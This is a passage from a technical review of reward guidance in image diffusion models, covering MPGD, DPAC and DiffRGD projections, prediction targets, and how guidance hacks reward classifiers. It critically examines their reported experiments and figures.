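DPS deviated strongly at the start of sampling, and MPGD without projection deviated moderately near the end. The projected version used VQGAN, a publicly available autoencoder. With time running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), projecting from 0.5 to 0 brought the inner products close to zero. In practice, projection ran only from 0.5 to 0.3 to save time, so it did not cover the last steps, where unprojected MPGD had deviated.

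This is weak evidence of tangency, because the score is a single direction and a 256×256 image has nearly 200,000 normal directions. Two random directions in a space that large have an inner product of about 0.002, so a faint noise pattern that no photograph contains would also pass the test. The measurement does rule out guidance that pushes straight against the score.

### Restoration

He and colleagues tested restoration by enlarging 64×64 images fourfold and removing Gaussian blur, both with noisy measurements, on 1,000 images each from FFHQ and ImageNet. The baselines were DPS, MCG and LGD-MC, which averages the loss over several randomly perturbed copies of the estimate. Realism was measured with the kernel Inception distance (KID), which is related to FID and is also better when lower. All three pixel-space variants beat the baselines on KID, LPIPS and speed when enlarging faces with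 20, 50 or 100 sampling steps, and projection improved realism by a wide margin.

That realism came with lower accuracy. DDNM is a restoration method that, unlike MPGD, requires the measurement matrix. On the same enlarging task with faces, a simplified DDNM had a PSNR of 27.53 decibels at 20 steps and 29.47 at 100. MPGD-Z had 25.40 and 24.97, so extra steps didn't help, and at 100 steps its squared error was nearly three times as large as DDNM's. DDNM's pictures had circular high-frequency patterns and over-smoothed areas. MPGD-Z's looked more detailed, but more of the detail was invented, which may be preferable in a holiday photograph but would be a serious fault in a medical scan.

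With few sampling steps, images with mostly white backgrounds kept visible grain from the measurement noise. He and colleagues report that projection reduced the grain but usually did not remove it.

### Faces

The face experiment best separates the effect of the projection from that of the shortcut. He and colleagues used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to guide a model of celebrity portraits towards 1,000 reference faces in 50 steps. The identity loss is the distance between ArcFace's features of the generated and reference faces. FreeDoM, one of the baselines, differentiates through the diffusion network.

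| Method | KID | Identity loss | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.41 |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.65 |
| LGD-MC | 0.0448 | 0.678 | 14.64 |
| MPGD without projection | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.82 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.78 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.93 |

The shortcut alone had the lowest identity loss and the worst KID of any method, which fits the argument that it keeps the part of the gradient normal to the manifold. MPGD-Z reversed about 90% of the shortcut's increase in KID and lost 7% of its reduction in identity loss. MPGD-AE reversed about 20% of the increase and lost 2% of the reduction. On these figures, moving the code (MPGD-Z) protects realism much better than passing the gradient through the encoder (MPGD-AE), as the two-pixel example suggests.

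The evidence is limited because the KID values differ by at most 0.0031 and have no error bars. All three variants also used the same guidance weight of 0.015 (the preprint by He and colleagues lists a tenth of that for the unprojected one), so the comparison doesn't match them on reward. Lowering the unprojected guidance until its identity loss matched MPGD-Z's might have recovered some of the same realism, but the experiment doesn't show how much. FreeDoM, which uses no autoencoder, ended up close to MPGD-Z on both measures.

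ArcFace also supplied both the guidance and the test, so any hacking of ArcFace would count as success. ArcFace recognises people by their facial landmarks, and He and colleagues found it very hard to steer features that it doesn't detect, such as skin tone. A portrait with the right landmarks and the wrong skin tone gets a good score, and projection won't correct it if it is realistic.

### Style

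For the latent version, He and colleagues paired 1,000 random paintings with 1,000 text prompts and used Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, to generate images guided by each painting's style and its prompt. The style loss compares correlations between CLIP features (Gram matrices) in the painting and in the generated image. The CLIP score measures how well the image fits the prompt.

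| Method | Style loss (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 761.0 | 31.61 | 13.89 | 10.80 |
| FreeDoM | 498.8 | 30.14 | 26.50 | 17.30 |
| LGD-MC | 404.0 | 21.16 | 37.43 | 31.65 |
| MPGD-LDM | 441.0 | 26.61 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

MPGD-LDM falls between the baselines on both style and CLIP score. It followed the style better than FreeDoM but lost over three times as much of the CLIP score. He et al. call this the sweet spot, but their user study gives only mild support. Judges preferred MPGD-LDM overall to FreeDoM by 49% to 45%, and to LGD-MC by 53% to 43%, on 100 images per method. On fit to the prompt, they preferred FreeDoM to MPGD-LDM by 66% to 32%.

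The experiment did not measure realism. The MPGD-LDM variant should preserve the manifold without any projection, but neither the metrics nor the survey questions tested this directly. The failed images that He and colleagues describe still look realistic. Given a realistic painting as the style reference, the method produced something like a photograph, probably because the style loss did not distinguish between the two.

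### The speed-up

He and colleagues report that MPGD achieves a speed-up of up to 3.8 times over the baselines at the same number of diffusion steps, but they don't say which experiment produced that figure. The timings in the two tables above give speed-ups of 1.3 to 2.5 times, so the 3.8 figure presumably comes from the restoration tests, whose timings appear only in a plot. Projection reduces the gain. On faces, MPGD-AE took 34% longer than the shortcut alone and MPGD-Z 19% longer, and the variant with the best realism was 1.5 times as fast as FreeDoM.

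### How hacking gets past the encoder

The MPGD experiments give the clearest sign that projection delays off-manifold hacking but doesn't stop it. He and colleagues used MPGD-AE with CLIP to guide the portrait model towards "a headshot of a person wearing red lipstick", varying how many times the sampler re-noised the image and repeated the guidance within a step. With 7 and 15 repeats, unnatural artefacts appeared in the background despite the projection. The researchers suspect that endless optimisation with finite steps would take the image far from the data.

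One explanation is that an encoder doesn't filter out unusual patterns and may amplify them. *CAT* (2025) studies protective perturbations, faint changes that people add to their pictures so that latent diffusion models can't learn from them. These perturbations work by distorting the picture's latent code, and *CAT* counters them by retraining the autoencoder to reconstruct the perturbed pictures accurately. This fix would have a drawback for MPGD, because an autoencoder that accurately reproduces an adversarial pattern leaves it in the image that the reward model scores.

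*Hybrid-Domain Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems via Latent Flow Matching* (2026) reports the same weakness in restoration. Steps in pixel space leave artefacts in the estimate, and the encoder often maps them to codes for the wrong content. The paper instead uses decoder inversion, which searches for the code whose decoded image is closest to the estimate, without using the encoder. This improved results by 3.4 decibels over projecting with the encoder, which is less than half the squared error, but it requires an optimisation during sampling. It is closer to what MPGD's theory requires, since it looks for the nearest image that the decoder can produce. It still can't remove an artefact that the decoder can produce.

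### How hacking gets past the decoder

Guidance can push a latent diffusion model's codes off the manifold of realistic images, although He and colleagues argue that it can't because every code decodes to a point on the manifold. If they were right, a random code would decode to a realistic picture, and nobody would need to train a diffusion model on codes. Stable Diffusion's codes for a 512×512 image contain 16,384 numbers. If real images varied in 1,000 directions, as in the earlier illustration, more than 15,000 directions in the code space would lead away from them.

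The average of two good codes can be a bad code. *Solving Inverse Problems with Latent Diffusion Models via Hard Data Consistency* (2023) averaged the codes of two images and got a blurry, unrealistic picture, which it gives as a reason why DPS works poorly on codes. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced PSLD, adds that many codes can explain the same measurement, so the gradient may pull towards several of them at once. The same presumably applies to rewards, since many different pictures score well.

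Deliberate attacks can damage the decoder's output more than averaging does. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) altered the codes of well-trained autoencoders so that the decoder's output collapsed, using only the decoder's outputs. Reward guidance also changes codes in whatever way raises a score, although collapse is not its goal. It uses more information than that attack did, because it differentiates through the decoder. *SILO* (2025) traces artefacts in restoration to this differentiation and avoids it by learning a version of the measurement that acts on codes directly. The equivalent for guidance would be a reward model trained on codes, which could not be just any ready-made image network.

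In *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between the distribution of codes during guided restoration and the distribution the diffusion model learned for the same noise level. They argue that a manifold that is flat in pixel space would not stay flat in code space, because the decoder is highly nonlinear. After each guidance step, their fix adds small random steps along the diffusion model's score, restricted to directions that don't disturb the fit to the measurement. For removing motion blur from faces, this cut PSLD's FID from 106 to 75, while the projection by Zirvi and colleagues gave 108. For enlarging images, their fix made little difference (64 to 62), and it didn't help another solver, LatentDAPS, on either task. So drift in code space seems to explain much of the damage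 in some settings and little of it in others.

### The shortcut with newer reward models

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, tested the shortcut's central choice, skipping the Jacobian, on FLUX, a newer latent text-to-image model. They guided a flow map, a network that turns a noisy code into a finished one in a single step. They compared a gradient passed back through the flow map, which includes its Jacobian, with one that leaves the Jacobian out, as MPGD does.

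Skipping the Jacobian did little harm with restoration losses. For enlarging dog photographs, FID was 25.5 without it and 29.5 with it, and for faces it was 62.6 without and 56.0 with. Skipping it did more harm with reward models. Huang and colleagues guided towards a mixture of human-preference scorers and CLIP, then evaluated the images with GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to test whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. The detectors weren't used in the guidance, so hacking the reward models shouldn't raise the GenEval score. The flow map scored 0.668 without guidance. After 100 network evaluations, guidance scored 0.766 without the Jacobian and 0.800 with it. Huang and colleagues report that skipping the Jacobian gives higher reward but also causes artefacts and, often, reward hacking.

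They also borrowed MPGD's style loss. FlowChef, which takes the same kind of shortcut from a one-step estimate of the clean code, produced visible artefacts, while DPS barely picked up the style. The version with the flow map's Jacobian transferred the style and kept the content best. This contradicts the idea that working on codes makes the shortcut safe. Measurement losses are harder to exploit than reward models, which may be why MPGD looked so good on restoration.

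Keeping the Jacobian was not enough by itself either. With preference scorers, Huang and colleagues got better GenEval scores at every computing budget when they guided only the first quarter of sampling. Guiding to the end produced over-optimised images with artefacts.

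## Projecting guidance with the diffusion model's own geometry

An autoencoder gives guidance a second network to exploit. Two later methods, DPAC and DiffRGD, need no autoencoder because they project the gradient using only quantities the diffusion model already computes. Each removes one direction from the gradient, whereas projecting onto the data manifold removes nearly all of them.

### Removing the component along the score

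Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, start from a classifier's gradient $g$ and the diffusion model's score $s$, and subtract from $g$ its component along $s$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\langle g,s\rangle}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

For $g=(3,4)$ and $s=(0,2)$, the inner product is 8 and $\|s\|^2$ is 4, so the rule subtracts $2s=(0,4)$ and leaves $(3,0)$. The score is the gradient of the log-density, so the remainder is tangent to a surface of equal density. The score is also a multiple of the predicted noise, so DPAC removes the part of $g$ parallel to that noise.

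Guidance applies only in the last fifth of sampling. At each guided step, the sampler denoises as usual, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, projects it, rescales it to length 1 and moves the image by a chosen step size $\eta$. The guidance is meant to attack the classifier by making it predict a different class from the one the diffusion model is generating, so a successful DPAC image is a realistic picture that hacks its reward model.

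### The least-drift argument

Lee and colleagues measure drift by comparing whole sampling paths with and without guidance. If guidance adds a push $u_t$ at time $t$, scaled relative to the sampler's own noise, Girsanov's theorem gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of paths:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt$$

The divergence between the finished images can't exceed this. Under further assumptions, the square root of FID is at most a constant times the square root of the divergence, plus an error term. Weaker guidance therefore lowers the limit on how far the images can drift.

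The next step is to choose the direction of the push. Let $p_t$ be the density of noisy images. A push $u_t$ leaves $p_t$ unchanged if $\nabla\cdot(p_t u_t)=0$, meaning that as much probability flows into every small region as flows out. Lee and colleagues call such pushes tangential. They show that, among tangential pushes with the same gain in the classifier's objective, the one with the least energy is the projection of the gain's gradient onto the tangential set. Computing that projection is infeasible in high dimensions, so DPAC removes only the gradient's component along the score.

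The proof compares tangential pushes with one another, not with the raw gradient. In the example, a step of length 1 along $(3,4)$ gains 5, while a step of length 1 along $(3,0)$ gains 3. To gain 5, the projected step needs a length of 5/3, which takes 2.8 times the energy. By the path measure, the raw gradient uses the least energy of any direction for the same gain.

A strictly tangential push also can't gain anything. It leaves the distribution of images exactly as it was, so the classifier's average output stays the same too. Writing $\psi$ for the expected final objective given the current noisy image, integration by parts shows this:

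$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\nabla\psi\cdot u_t]=-\int\psi\,\nabla\cdot(p_t u_t)\,dx=0$$

DPAC works because its approximation is not strictly tangential. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, identify what the approximation leaves out. A guidance field $g$ preserves the density only if

$$\nabla\cdot g + g\cdot\nabla\log p_t = 0$$

Removing the component of guidance along the score makes the second term zero and leaves the first, the divergence. Suppose the noisy samples form a round cloud and guidance moves each sample towards the top along a circle around the cloud's centre. The original cloud has the same density all along each circle, but the samples still pile up at the top. Guidance needs some of this piling up to steer, and Esmati and colleagues regard the divergence as the source of the steering signal.

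They studied classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt and uses no reward model. With this method, the divergence stayed small for most of sampling and rose sharply in the last few steps, so they weakened guidance towards the end. But DPAC guides only near the end. The same rise may not occur with a classifier's gradient, but the least-drift argument gives no reason to expect DPAC's window to be safe.

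### DPAC's attack experiments

Lee and colleagues generated 13 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet and 200 steps. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's list. They used the same ResNet-50 to compute the gradient and to check whether the attack had succeeded. The baseline, AdvDiff, uses the raw gradient, and both methods started from the same noise. Rescaling the step breaks the link to Girsanov's theorem, so they estimated drift as an energy, a sum of squared pushes.

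| Step size | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | AdvDiff energy | DPAC success | DPAC FID | DPAC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 40 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 160 | 100% | 33.90 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 337.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350.4 |

At the largest step size, AdvDiff's images collapse, while DPAC's degrade much less. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference, and an energy reduction of about 66% at every scale, to the projection.

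The energies suggest another explanation. In all five rows, they equal $40\eta^2$ for AdvDiff and $13.504\eta^2$ for DPAC. Energies computed from the lengths of real gradients would be unlikely to be fixed multiples of $\eta^2$. A guidance update of length $\eta$ at each of the 40 steps in the last fifth of sampling gives exactly $40\eta^2$. If the lengths instead grow linearly from zero to $\eta$, the sum of their squares is $13.504\eta^2$. DPAC's lower energy therefore looks like the result of using a ramped schedule instead of a constant one, although Lee and colleagues describe the same injection mechanism for both methods.

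If the schedules differed, DPAC took smaller steps in every row. DPAC's advantage under strong guidance disappears at similar energies. AdvDiff has an FID of 39.90 at an energy of 1,000, and DPAC has 44.89 at 1,350.

The fairest comparison is at nearly equal attack success. AdvDiff reaches 97.1% with an FID of 35.35, and DPAC reaches 97.9% with an FID of 34.58, but at a higher energy (13.5 against 10). The FID gap of about 0.8 means little, because FIDs in the same paper differed by 0.08 in one test and 0.31 in another between two versions of the same method. Lee and colleagues had compared two ways of measuring angles in the projection, but the second only multiplies the first by a number that cancels in the formula.

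### Staying on the noisy shell

*DiffRGD* constrains the size of the noise instead. In a sampler that adds fresh noise, the next noisy image is a predicted mean $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. As with the noisy shell described earlier, nearly all possible next images lie close to a sphere. For an image of $n$ numbers, this sphere is centred on $\mu$ and has radius $\sigma\sqrt n$. Each step then runs as follows.

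1. The sampler draws the next image $x$ as usual and records its distance from the mean, $\rho=\|x-\mu\|$.
2. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x$, through the clean-image estimate.
3. It removes the radial part of $g$, which leaves $g_{\tan}=g-\frac{\langle g,\,x-\mu\rangle}{\|x-\mu\|^2}(x-\mu)$.
4. It takes a step of size $\lambda$ and rescales the result back onto the sphere:

$$x \leftarrow \mu+\rho\,\frac{x-\mu-\lambda g_{\tan}}{\|x-\mu-\lambda g_{\tan}\|}$$

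It repeats steps 2 to 4 three times. For example, let $\mu=(0,0)$, $x=(0,5)$, $g=(-3,4)$ and $\lambda=1$. The tangent part of the gradient is $(-3,0)$, the step moves $x$ to $(3,5)$, and rescaling to length 5 gives $(2.57, 4.29)$. The image can't move further than the diameter of the sphere, however strong the gradient, whereas DPS has no such limit.

An earlier method, DSG (2024), uses nearly the same sphere as DiffRGD. It mixes the random noise direction with the direction that lowers the loss, then rescales the result to length exactly $\sigma\sqrt n$. DiffRGD objects that a fixed radius isn't faithful to a Gaussian, which is correct but hardly matters in practice, since for 196,608 numbers the radius typically varies by only 0.16%. Any improvement more likely comes from DiffRGD's repeated gradient steps, each computed at the image's new position. These steps also make it slower. When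 guiding faces, DiffRGD takes 16.5 seconds per image and DSG takes 4.5.

With 1,000 sampling steps, DiffRGD had an FID of 21.9 (lower is better) when filling in missing pixels in 150 face photographs, against 36.3 for DSG, 42.7 for DPS and 68.2 for MPGD. It also did best at enlarging images. ADMMDiff was more accurate at removing motion blur (27.3 decibels against 25.8).

The test closest to reward guidance steers portraits towards a given layout of hair, skin and other regions. The guidance loss is the distance between a segmentation network's outputs for the generated image and for a reference portrait. The overlap in the table is mIoU, which measures afterwards how well the two layouts match (1 is perfect). The developers varied the strength of both spherical methods on 100 images:

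| Method | Strength | Overlap | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.05 | 0.53 | 95.7 |
| DSG | 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.0 |
| DSG | 0.2 | 0.90 | 157.8 |
| DSG | 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.8 |
| DiffRGD | 10 | 0.74 | 80.7 |
| DiffRGD | 30 | 0.82 | 89.0 |
| DiffRGD | 50 | 0.84 | 93.5 |
| DiffRGD | 100 | 0.86 | 108.3 |

At nearly equal overlap (0.76 and 0.74), DiffRGD's FID is 29 points lower, so weaker guidance alone doesn't explain its advantage. DSG reaches a higher overlap, but its images are far less realistic. FIDs from so few images are inflated and only support comparisons within the table. The overlap is also measured with the same kind of network that supplies the guidance, so it can't rule out reward hacking.

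DSG keeps every sample on its sphere at every guided step, but the FID in its last row still reaches 248.8, so an image can be badly damaged even with exactly the right amount of noise.

To measure drift, the developers divided the squared length of the noise separating each intermediate image from the finished one by its expected value. Without drift, the ratio should be 1.

| Step (counting down to 0) | DPS | DiffRGD |
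|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| 60 | 1.012 | 1.006 |
| 40 | 1.102 | 1.048 |
| 20 | 1.801 | 1.374 |

DiffRGD roughly halves the excess but does not remove it. Each sphere is centred on a mean that the model predicts from an already guided image, so the centres can drift even if the image stays on each sphere. The comparison has no unguided run, so it is unclear how much of the remaining excess, if any, comes from guidance.

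DiffRGD also needs fresh noise at each step to define the sphere, so it doesn't apply directly to deterministic samplers or to flow-matching models such as FLUX.

### Three meanings of "tangent"

MPGD, DPAC and DiffRGD all keep the part of the gradient that is tangent to a surface, but the surface differs between methods. The last column uses the earlier example of a 256×256 image whose manifold has 1,000 dimensions.

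| Tangent to | Used by | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The data manifold | MPGD | 195,608 |
| A surface of equal density | DPAC | 1 |
| The noisy shell | DiffRGD and DSG | 1 |

In a diagram of two-pixel images, the three are easy to confuse because there is only one normal direction to remove. If real images lie on the horizontal axis and the current image sits above it, the score points straight down, so removing a step's component along the score leaves a purely horizontal step. When there are 195,608 normal directions, removing one leaves the step free to move in the other 195,607.

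Neither projection stops guidance from adding a faint checkerboard. The checkerboard's overlap with a random noise direction is about 0.002, so projecting out that direction removes around 0.0005% of the pattern's squared length. On the shell, guidance can replace some random noise with checkerboard without changing the total length. Neither projection uses any information about which patterns appear in photographs. The denoiser has that information, and DiffRGD uses it because its gradient passes through the denoiser's Jacobian, while DPAC's gradient skips the denoiser.

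The single direction removed is the score, though, and the denoiser moves the image along it. A gradient that opposes denoising therefore has a large component in that direction, and deleting this component stops guidance from undoing the denoiser's work. This may prevent some collapses under strong guidance, but it doesn't filter out adversarial patterns. DPAC's success rates of 98% to 100% at all but the smallest step size show that enough of the gradient remains to fool the classifier.

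Esmati and colleagues measured how much weakening the guidance component along the score improves classifier-free guidance by itself. This change lowered FID from 38.75 to 37.93 and raised precision from 0.39 to 0.41. Also reducing guidance towards the end of sampling produced most of the improvement, bringing FID to 31.96 and precision to 0.54.

### Can projection remove too much?

By contrast, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *ManifoldGD* that strict projection onto the data manifold's tangent directions "risks over smoothing by constraining exploration of valid manifold regions". They generate small synthetic training sets by guiding a latent diffusion model towards typical examples of each class. To find the tangent directions, they add noise to the latent codes of real images, take the 300 nearest to the current sample, and keep the three directions in which these vary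 most. The projection removes every other direction from the guidance, including any that carry fine but real variation.

None of their ablations tests the warning directly. When one, two, three, four or five directions were kept, a classifier trained on the synthetic images reached 58.6, 58.5, 59.5, 58.2 and 57.9% accuracy, respectively, on a ten-class dataset. Three directions did best, but only by about a point. Accuracy and FID improved as guidance was extended to the first 25 of 50 steps and worsened when it ran much longer, but that test did not vary the strictness of the projection. Shrinking the neighbourhood during sampling added 0.3 to 0.5 points.

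Subtracting all of the normal part leaves exactly the tangent part, so it is the same as strict projection unless the subtraction has a weight below 1. Roy and colleagues present the subtraction as a more flexible alternative, but their main formula has no such weight. Their images also varied more with the projection than without it, whereas over-smoothing would reduce variation.

Esmati and colleagues provide the nearest direct comparison of full and partial removal. Completely removing the component along the score gave an FID of 31.47, and keeping a small part of it gave 31.39. For a projection that removes one direction, the choice made no noticeable difference.

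## Guiding models that predict the clean image directly

Projection methods leave the diffusion model unchanged and correct the gradient or the step. Lee and Lee argue that drift also depends on what the diffusion network was trained to predict. Many networks predict the noise in the image, others predict the velocity (the clean image minus the noise), and a few recent ones predict the clean image itself. Guidance needs an estimate of the clean image, so the sampler has to convert a noise or velocity prediction into one, and the conversion can magnify the network's errors.

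### The recovery formulas

In this section, time runs the other way from the earlier formulas, with $t=0$ for pure noise and $t=1$ for the finished image. The noisy image is a straight mixture of the clean image and the noise:

$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

Solving for $x$ gives a recovery formula for each kind of output. The error factor is the number by which the formula multiplies the network's error.

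| Network predicts | Clean-image estimate | Error factor | Factor at $t=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise $\epsilon$ | $(z_t-(1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta)/t$ | $(1-t)/t$ | 19 |
| Velocity $v=x-\epsilon$ | $z_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$ | $1-t$ | 0.95 |
| Clean image $x$ | $x_\theta$ | 1 | 1 |

At $t=0.05$, the noisy image is almost all noise. A sampler with a noise-predicting network estimates the clean image by subtracting 0.95 times the predicted noise and multiplying the remainder by 20. An error of 0.01 in the predicted noise at some pixel therefore shifts the estimate by 0.19, about a tenth of the full range when pixel values run from −1 to 1. The same error in a velocity prediction shifts the estimate by only 0.0095.

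These factors also affect the guidance gradient. Lee and Lee guide with DPS, which passes the reward gradient back through the denoiser's Jacobian. An ideal Jacobian removes the gradient's component normal to the data manifold, but a trained network's response to movement in a normal direction is never exactly right. Suppose it is off by 0.01 at $t=0.05$. The Jacobian then keeps 0.19 of the normal component if the network predicts noise, and about 0.01 if it predicts either of the other two targets. For data with unit variance on a flat subspace, the Jacobian keeps only 0.055 of the tangent component. A small error can therefore make a noise-predicting model pass on a larger fraction of the normal component than of the tangent component in the early steps, where guidance has to act.

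### When the factors matter

With a perfect network, the choice of prediction target would make no difference, as *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. At $t=0.05$, the ideal noise prediction has 1/19 the error of the ideal clean-image prediction, because the noisy image already shows most of the noise. Converting the noise prediction to a clean image multiplies its error by 19, which cancels this advantage exactly. All three ideal networks also give the same blurred average early in sampling, so predicting the clean image directly doesn't sharpen it.

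The argument therefore depends on how far real networks fall short of the ideal. To match a clean-image network at $t=0.05$, a noise-predicting network has to reproduce nearly 200,000 random numbers with an error 19 times smaller. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) points out that this requirement holds even in directions that contain little image information, because the noise there still has to cancel.

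In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) trained a transformer that cuts a 256×256 image into patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers, as many as the network uses internally to represent it, so the network has little room to carry the noise through. Predicting the clean image gave an FID of 8.62, far better than predicting velocity (96.53) or noise (372.38). The experiment did not use a reward model.

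If the network's error were the same whichever quantity it predicted, predicting velocity would give the smallest total error. Lee and Lee add up the errors over a whole sampling run, assuming that the network's error is the same at every step. Starting from $t=0.05$, the totals are 2.05 times that error for noise, 0.95 for the clean image and 0.45 for velocity. Predicting the clean image therefore gives a smaller total than predicting velocity only if the velocity network's error is more than about 2.1 times the clean-image network's. Lee and Lee expect the velocity network's error to be larger because velocity contains noise in every direction, whereas clean images vary in only a few. They estimate that noise errors are 68 to 87 times as large as clean-image errors on ImageNet, but they get this by counting dimensions, not by measuring any network's error.

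### Lines in a high-dimensional space

In their toy experiment, the data lie near two crossed lines in a plane inside a space of up to 512 dimensions. For each number of dimensions, they trained three small fully connected networks that differed only in their prediction target. They then used a separate classifier to guide 10,000 samples from each network towards one line. A sample counted as on the manifold if its distance from the line was within the range that holds 95% of real points.

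| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8% | 76.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Velocity | 96.2% | 97.5% | 91.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% |
| Clean image | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 72.4% | 93.3% |

The seemingly decisive results in the last column may have little to do with guidance. The experiment has no unguided run, and Li and He had found in a very similar test that noise and velocity prediction fail at 512 dimensions even without guidance. Their network also had 256 hidden units, too few to carry 512 independent noise values. At 512 dimensions, only 56.6% of samples from Lee and Lee's noise-predicting network landed in the target class, close to chance for two classes, so the network seems to have failed to generate the data at all.

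The two-dimensional column is better evidence that guidance pushes samples off the line. The networks have plenty of capacity in two dimensions, and Li and He's noise and velocity models began to struggle only at 16, yet a third of the guided noise-prediction samples still missed the line.

The measure also ignores drift in the other 510 directions, because it projects each sample back onto the plane before computing the distance. The dip to 72.4% at 128 dimensions, followed by 93.3% at 512, suggests that a single training run can be off by tens of points. A second version with two half-circles gave a steadier decline for clean-image prediction, to 85.8% at 512 dimensions, compared with 11.2% for velocity prediction and 0.0% for noise prediction.

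How well clean-image prediction does also depends on the network. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, built small images from 16 known frequency patterns and measured the energy in each generated image that lay outside those patterns, again without guidance. With a fully connected network, this energy was 0.007 for clean-image prediction, 238 for velocity and 2,073 for noise. With a U-Net, a convolutional design common in image diffusion, velocity did best (0.0010, against 0.0015 for the clean image and 0.0090 for noise). The toy experiment used a fully connected network, the kind that favours clean-image prediction more.

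### The bird benchmark

For real images, Lee and Lee used 143 bird species that fall under 30 of ImageNet's bird classes. The diffusion model's class label steers each image towards a broad class, such as hummingbird, and the gradient of a species classifier steers it towards one species within that class. A different classifier is used to evaluate the images, so fooling the first one isn't enough to score well. For each setting, they generated 64 images per species, or 9,152 in all.

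The comparison covers published models of similar quality. DiT, which predicts noise, and SiT, which predicts velocity, share an architecture and work on an autoencoder's codes. PixelFlow, which predicts velocity, and JiT, which predicts the clean image, work directly on pixels. JiT is Li and He's transformer, and JiT-H is the largest of the three versions tested.

Because FID against ImageNet rises even when guidance succeeds, Lee and Lee introduced Child FID, which they define as the FID between images guided towards a class and real images of that class. In practice, they pooled all 9,152 guided images and compared them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 bird species, so a realistic picture of the wrong species raises the score little or not at all. The bird fills at least half of every photograph, so Child FID may also fall when guidance merely produces closer crops.

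| Model | Predicts | Child FID, unguided | Child FID at about 26.6% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Clean image | 41.0 | 32.9 | 26.9% |
| SiT | Velocity | 41.6 | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| DiT | Noise | 42.8 | 38.1 | 29.6% |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | 44.1 | not reached | 20.5% |

The first three models reach the same accuracy on the judging classifier, so they can be compared at matched reward. JiT-H's lead over DiT grew from 1.8 points before guidance to 5.2 after, a gain of about 3.4. Its lead over SiT grew from 0.6 to 1.8 points, which is still too small to rely on with one random seed per setting.

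Strong guidance damages PixelFlow's images. As guidance strengthened, its Child FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 and then worsened to 47.7, while accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.1%. Lee and Lee contrast this with JiT-H, whose Child FID they describe as falling throughout. In their full results, however, it falls to 30.6 at strength 8 and then rises to 31.4 at strength 10, so JiT-H also worsens, but later and much less than PixelFlow. JiT-H's FID against ImageNet also rose from 5.5 to 14.8 over the sweep, about as much as DiT's (5.5 to 14.2).

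They also derived that a clean-image model should tolerate about 20 times stronger guidance than a noise-predicting one, and found a ratio of 16 (strength 8 for JiT-H against 0.5 for DiT). This is weak support for the derivation because DiT's sweep stopped at 0.5 while its Child FID was still falling, and a unit of strength may not mean the same thing for codes as for pixels.

### What it costs in reward

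Raising the guidance strength beyond 3 barely changes JiT-H's accuracy, which was 26.6% at strength 3 and stayed between 26.0% and 26.9% up to strength 10. DiT's accuracy kept rising with stronger guidance, to 29.6%. At the strong settings that Lee and Lee compare (strength 8 for JiT-H and 0.5 for DiT), JiT-H is less accurate than DiT (26.0% against 29.6%) but has a better Child FID (30.6 against 36.7; lower is better).

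They attribute DiT's extra accuracy to a narrow set of patterns that the classifier scores highly. In random samples under strong guidance, many of DiT's birds share a pose and a plain dark background, most obviously the black swans and painted buntings. JiT-H's birds keep their variety but lose fine detail and show posterisation (flat bands of colour instead of smooth shading).

Precision and recall complicate the claim that DiT's images leave the manifold. DiT's precision was 0.24 under weak guidance and 0.19 under the strongest, while the JiT models stayed between 0.17 and 0.19, so by this measure DiT's images looked at least as real. But they covered less of the real data than JiT-H's did, with a recall of at most 0.49 against 0.59. The smallest JiT covered even less, with a recall of 0.37. DiT's combination of comparable or higher precision and lower recall than JiT-H is closer to on-manifold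 hacking, where the model repeats a few plausible pictures, than to artefacts no photograph contains. Guidance can't explain the whole gap in recall between DiT and JiT-H, since DiT's recall was never high and fell only to about 0.45 at full strength.

Lee and Lee prefer JiT-H's failures because a user who gets a realistic picture of the wrong species can try again, whereas a collapsed model keeps returning the same images. At these accuracies, the user would need about 3.8 attempts on average with JiT-H and 3.4 with DiT. Retrying helps only if someone notices that the species is wrong.

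### Style transfer and restoration

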